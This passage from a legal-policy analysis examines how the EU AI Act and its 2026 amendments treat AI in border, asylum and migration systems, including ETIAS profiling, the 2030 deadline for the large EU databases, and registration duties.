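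Article 78 limits what supervisors may pass on. If disclosing confidential information about a border system would jeopardise public and national security interests, they must first consult the deployer and the authority that supplied the information, but this does not give either a veto. Supervisors may not exchange the sensitive operational data of border, immigration and asylum authorities. The Act defines such data by reference to criminal offences, so an ordinary asylum file should not qualify.

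Immigration and asylum authorities still keep the technical documentation of their own systems on their premises under the 2021 rule, but they must give the supervisor immediate access or a copy on request.

### The criticism of March 2024

The European Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Access Now, EDRi, PICUM, AlgorithmWatch, Statewatch and others responded with a joint statement, the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition's *A dangerous precedent* (2024). Several of its claims are correct, but others go further than the Act's text supports.

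The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition does not extend to migration, and the legislators refused to ban discriminatory risk assessments and forecasts that facilitate pushbacks. The Act's other bans do bind border authorities. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, for example, scoring migrants' trustworthiness over time and across contexts may amount to prohibited social scoring.

The coalition is partly wrong that the high-risk list omits biometric identification, fingerprint scanners and forecasting tools. Point 1 covers remote biometric identification, and point 7(d) covers identifying people in migration control, whether or not it happens remotely. An AI fingerprint scanner that identifies someone during an immigration check should therefore be high-risk. The coalition has a better case on scanners that police use for ordinary identity checks, which are neither remote nor part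 of migration control. It is also right about forecasting tools, as long as nobody applies the forecasts to individuals.

**AI in the EU's large databases need not comply until 2030.** This is true of systems in place before a cut-off date.

Companies may export systems that are banned in the EU, because the Act contains no export ban. The Act applies to systems on the EU market, systems in use in the EU, and systems abroad whose output is used in the EU.

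Statewatch writes in *EU's secretive security AI plans need critical democratic scrutiny, says new report* that the Act "will provide no protection" to visa applicants outside the EU. Article 2 covers "affected persons" only if they are in the EU, which may deprive these applicants of some individual rights. But the Act's requirements on accuracy and human oversight still apply to a consulate's software, and point 7(c) expressly names visa applications.

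Authorities are exempt from the most important safeguards. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition calls the result a parallel legal framework. This fairly describes the transparency rules, but border systems must still meet the main requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The coalition also calls the national security exclusion a blanket exemption, although the adopted wording covers only systems that serve such purposes exclusively.

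Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, with separate rules for law enforcement. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in decisions that significantly affect them, unless other EU or national law restricts it. The asylum seeker in the example should therefore learn of the tool, which the Council's 2022 text did not guarantee. The statement overstates the problem when it says the missing public entries will make it "impossible" for affected people, civil society and journalists to find out where authorities use AI. The claim is closer to the truth for journalists and researchers, who can look for procurement notices or file freedom-of-information requests but have no central list.

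The best reply to the critics is that the Council had wanted no registration at all. The closed section improves on that position by giving independent supervisors a list of systems and users. However, the public cannot see even the name and purpose of each system, which the 2021 proposal would have disclosed. Article 49(4) applies to software that evaluates asylum claims as well as to surveillance tools.

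Much now depends on how active the supervisors are. Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel whom Maggiore and colleagues interviewed, points out that oversight usually begins only after a violation. She adds that vulnerable people often cannot complain or do not trust that they will be taken seriously. If so, supervisors will have to use the closed register to choose systems for inspection rather than wait for asylum seekers to complain.

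## Border databases, the 2030 deadline and the 2026 amendments

The Act's other special term for border authorities gives AI in the EU's shared border, asylum and police databases until 31 December 2030 to comply if it goes into service before 2 August 2027. This is stricter than the Commission's 2021 draft, which would have exempted such systems permanently. In 2026 the EU postponed most of the Act's rules on high-risk AI but did not change the database deadline. However, the postponement changed how the deadline works for components launched late in 2027.

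### The databases in Annex X

Annex X lists the laws governing six databases and a framework that connects them. The EU agency eu-LISA runs the central systems. Border guards, police, consulates and asylum offices in the member states search them and add records.

| System | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Schengen Information System | Holds alerts on wanted and missing people, entry bans and stolen objects | Running since 1995, in its current version since 2023 |
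| Visa Information System | Stores visa applications with photos and fingerprints | Running since 2011 |
| Eurodac | Stores fingerprints of asylum seekers and people who crossed a border irregularly | Running since 2003; a law that widens it applies from June 2026 |
| Entry/Exit System | Records when non-EU visitors on short stays enter and leave | Running since October 2025 |
| ETIAS | Issues travel permits to visitors who need no visa | Launch scheduled for the last quarter of 2026 |
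| ECRIS-TCN | Shows which member states have convicted a non-EU national | Still in development in 2025 |
| Interoperability framework | Lets authorities search the databases together and compare biometric data across them | Partly running; the Entry/Exit System uses its biometric matching |

### Where the databases use AI

Biometric matching is the most widespread use. When a visitor who needs no visa first reaches the EU's border, an officer takes her photo and four fingerprints for the Entry/Exit System. The shared matching service converts them into templates (numerical descriptions of their features) and searches the stored templates for similar ones. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it reports a possible match. A false match could attach a stranger's overstay to her file. Searching a whole database to find out who someone is should count as identification, which is high-risk under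 point 7(d) of Annex III.

ETIAS also profiles travellers. The 2018 regulation that created it sets out the procedure:

1. A visitor applies online. She gives her passport details, address, education and occupation, and answers questions about convictions, stays in conflict zones and orders to leave a country.
2. The central system compares her data with the other databases, with Europol and Interpol records, and with a watchlist.
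3. An algorithm compares her application with risk indicators, which are combinations of age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and type of job. The Commission defines the risks, partly from statistics on overstays and refusals at the border, and a unit at the border agency Frontex turns them into indicators.
4. If nothing matches, the system issues the permit automatically.
5. If something matches, the Frontex unit checks the match and passes the application to officials in a member state. They have to assess her individually, and may not refuse her automatically because she fits a risk indicator. She can appeal against a refusal.

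A 2021 law provides for similar indicators in the Visa Information System, but they leave out education and add the purpose of the trip and the country of destination. In ETIAS, a match determines whether an official reads the file. Consulates examine every visa application, so a match in the Visa Information System instead influences how the official reads it.

This profiling may not count as AI under the Act. Recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. If Frontex staff wrote each indicator by hand, the screening might fall outside the Act, and the 2030 deadline would not apply to it. The Act would probably cover the screening if a program learned the indicators from past overstays. Statewatch reports that eu-LISA is building tools to profile and assess travellers by algorithm, and DG HOME's slides listed both ETIAS and the Visa Information System as examples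 of high-risk AI.

### From a permanent exemption to a deadline

Article 83(1) of the Commission's proposal stated that the Act "shall not apply" to AI components of these databases if they were in service within a year of the Act's general date of application. The exemption had no end date, and a component would lose it only if the EU replaced or amended the database's own law and this led to a significant change in the component's design or purpose. Evaluations of the databases were to take the Act's requirements into account "where applicable".

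The Council kept this exemption in Article 83 of its general approach. It also extended the preparation period for the Act from two years to three, which made the cut-off for databases a year later. If the Council's version had become law in August 2024, any component in service before August 2028 could have stayed outside the Act indefinitely.

The Parliament's 2023 amendments would have given components already in service when the Act entered into force four years to comply, until August 2028. Components put into service later would have had no special treatment.

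The final text combines the two positions by setting a deadline, as the Parliament wanted, but more than two years later than the Parliament proposed. The cut-off of 2 August 2027 is a year after the general date of application, as in the Commission's original proposal. The current wording, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* page, no longer ends the grace period when the law governing a database changes. Legislators who amend that law, and whoever evaluates the database, need only take the Act's requirements into account.

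### Is it a total exemption?

Statewatch describes the clause as "a total exemption from the law until 2030" for the EU's large databases. This is close to the truth for the Act's main requirements. Until the end of 2030, the operator of a component launched in time does not have to show under the Act that the component's data are suitable, that it is accurate or that people can oversee it properly. The component does not have to be in the closed register either.

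But Article 111(1) expressly preserves the bans in Article 5. The European Commission's help site confirms that these bans apply to all AI systems, whenever they were launched. One of them prohibits predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime. An ETIAS tool that did this would be illegal now, although such a tool is less likely because each match is followed by an individual assessment.

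Data protection law and the safeguards in each database's own law also continue to apply, and they can be stricter than the AI Act. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities may not screen airline passenger data with self-learning systems that change the screening criteria without human review. The ruling concerned a different law, but such screening resembles ETIAS profiling, so a traveller could make similar arguments against ETIAS without waiting for 2030.

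The clause is also limited to components of the central databases that are in service before the cut-off. If a national visa office buys its own risk-scoring software and feeds it data from the Visa Information System, that software is probably not a "component" of the system, in which case it would come under the ordinary rules for public authorities.

Those rules differ less than Statewatch's phrase suggests. Under Article 111(2), public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring their older high-risk systems into line, five months less than the databases get. The European Commission gives 31 December 2030 for these systems as well, which does not match the law. A national system also loses its grace period early if its design changes significantly, while Article 111(1) sets no such condition for the databases.

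### Reasons for and against the delay

The Commission's worry that the Act would hold up the new databases was reasonable. The Entry/Exit System opened years late, and the databases depend on one another, so changing the shared matching service could require retesting several of them. Police also rely on the older databases every day. If the Schengen Information System had to stop matching because its paperwork was incomplete, officers might miss a wanted or missing person.

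Technical standards are also late. A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards can presume that its system meets the Act's requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

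These arguments are stronger for systems that existed before the Act than for ETIAS profiling, which was not in use when the EU adopted the Act in 2024. Logging, accuracy tests and human oversight are generally easier to build in before a system starts than to add afterwards. eu-LISA also had plenty of warning. Statewatch found that the agency drew up a roadmap of its planned and potential AI projects in October 2021, six months after the Commission published the draft Act. The agency has since told Statewatch that it is preparing an AI strategy, partly to ensure compliance.

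The number of people affected is another reason for an earlier deadline. Statewatch expects algorithms to profile millions of people who travel to the EU legally. Most will get their permit without noticing the profiling. But for those whom an indicator wrongly flags, the Act's requirements would be most useful in the first years, when operators are still finding the errors. A 2030 deadline for biometric matching and an earlier one for profiling would have fit the reasons better than a single date for both.

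### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would have started once standards and guidance were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III. Companies and authorities would not have known the date until the Commission announced it. The Council preferred fixed dates. In comments the Council collected, Denmark welcomed the fixed dates and wrote that a targeted extension of deadlines should remain the main aim of the package.

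This time the file went to the Antici Group (Simplification), a group of officials that helps prepare the ambassadors' meetings, instead of the telecoms working party. The Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. One dispute was over the Parliament's proposal to take products such as medical devices, toys and lifts largely out of the Act's high-risk rules. In its revised mandate of 17 April, the Council of the EU (2026) reported that no government supported "such a radical change", but it offered a compromise package. In the end, only machinery moved to separate rules.

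The Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council approved it on 29 June. The new regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

The main change for border and asylum systems is that most high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. In recital 40 of the amending regulation, the European Union justifies the postponement by citing late standards and member states' delays in setting up supervisors. It did not amend Article 111(1), so the databases keep their cut-off of 2 August 2027 and their deadline of 31 December 2030.

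### A component launched in late 2027

The amendment left Article 111(1) unchanged but moved the cut-off for ordinary high-risk systems in Article 111(2). That cut-off used to be 2 August 2026, a year before the one for databases. It is now the date on which the high-risk rules start to apply, which for Annex III systems is presumably 2 December 2027, four months after the database cut-off.

If eu-LISA launches a new profiling component for ETIAS in October 2027, the component will be too late for Article 111(1), which covers those launched before August 2027. Article 111(2) gives an ordinary grace period to high-risk systems "other than the systems referred to in paragraph 1". If that phrase excludes only components launched before August 2027, the new component gets the grace period. If it excludes every component of the databases, the new one must comply from 2 December 2027. The first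 reading fits the words better, because paragraph 1 describes the systems by their launch date as well as their function.

| Launch of a high-risk component | Must comply under the 2024 text | Must comply under the amended text |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | By 31 December 2030 | By 31 December 2030 |
| October 2027 | At launch | By 2 August 2030 on the first reading, from 2 December 2027 on the second |
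| January 2028 | At launch | At launch |

On the first reading, the amendment gives late database components almost three years they did not have before, although it does not mention them. The grace period would still end early for a component whose design changed significantly. It is also unclear whether the deadline in Article 111(2) covers systems meant for EU agencies, because it applies to systems meant for "public authorities" and other parts of the Act name EU agencies separately. The deadline should apply to ETIAS, which serves national officials as well as Frontex, but it is less clear whether it applies to a tool that only Frontex uses.

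The amendment also helps national authorities that buy their software. Under recital 39, the grace period depends on when the first unit of a type and model reached the market. If a company sells a dialect recognition tool to one asylum office in November 2027, other offices can buy the same unchanged tool in 2029 and still wait until August 2030 to comply. Until then, an asylum seeker may not be able to rely on the Act's duty to tell her about the tool, though data protection law gives her some rights to information.

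This gives companies and authorities a reason to launch before the cut-off. Rights groups objected to the delay on similar grounds. *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026) appeared on a human-rights website, and Tech Policy Press published *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. The Tech Policy Press article cites an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying. They found that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with NGOs, and concluded that the simplification packages came from corporate "wish-lists".

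The figures show who had access to the Commission, but not what changed as a result. They also provide little evidence about the databases, which public agencies run and whose deadline the package did not change. The point about early launches is better supported because it follows from the text of Article 111.

### Did the amendment delay registration?

The 2026 amendments postponed the duty to register in practice, but not clearly in law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* page, the amended dates postpone Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. The duty to register is in Article 49, which belongs to Section 5, so it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert likewise lists the duty as one that "formally remains applicable" in its entry *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*.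 Henning wrote more cautiously that the text could imply that companies still had to register by that date.

There are good arguments that the registration duty has little effect yet. Article 49 requires providers to register high-risk systems, but Article 6, which defines them, is in Section 1 and does not apply until December 2027. Article 26(8), which stops public authorities from using unregistered systems, does not apply until then either. Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems launched before the cut-off from the Act as a whole, which should include registration. A strict reader could reply that providers must register before launch, when the grace period has not yet begun. Recital 40 does not mention registration, so the mismatch may well be an oversight.

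There is no official database to register in yet. Henning reported in July 2026 that the Commission had pushed its launch back to the second half of 2027. eco's *The View from Brussels # 27-2026* (2026), an internet industry newsletter, gives the third quarter, based on the same report. What appears to be a trial version of the site is online, with the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* about registration.

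The supervisors who are supposed to read the closed section therefore have no entries for border systems. This gap could last well beyond the launch of the database, because border systems already in use may not have to appear in it until August 2030, and components of the large databases may not have to until the end of that year.

### Systems that providers judge not high-risk

The Commission had also wanted to drop the registration requirement for systems that providers exempt from high-risk status under Article 6(3), such as software that only transcribes asylum interviews. It considered the requirement disproportionate for systems that pose no significant risk.

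The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the change in their joint opinion of 20 January 2026. IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, a column from a privacy professionals' association, reports that industry largely welcomed it, while civil society and some legislators feared an enforcement loophole. Their concern is reasonable, because without an entry a supervisor might never learn that a provider had exempted its system.

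The Council sided with the critics here. The Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), dated 12 February, struck out the Commission's wording, called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", and proposed shorter entries instead. The final regulation follows this approach. Providers must still register these systems and document their assessment, which supervisors can request.

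The shorter entries omit the summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk (point 7 of Section B of Annex VIII) and the list of member states where the system is available (point 9). For most sectors, the summary is the greater loss. Providers of border systems never had to file it, so their entries lose only the list of countries. But since each national supervisor sees only its own part of the closed section, that list would have helped to show which supervisors a system concerns. Article 49(4) still requires the information in point 9 for border systems, although that point no longer exists.

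One change in the amendment could help with the closed register. Under the new Article 77, equality bodies and other fundamental rights authorities can ask the market surveillance authority for any information created or maintained under the Act that they need for their work. The market surveillance authority must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body could therefore try asking which AI systems the asylum office has registered, without first naming a system. The market surveillance authority might refuse on grounds of confidentiality, and it has no register to consult until the database opens.
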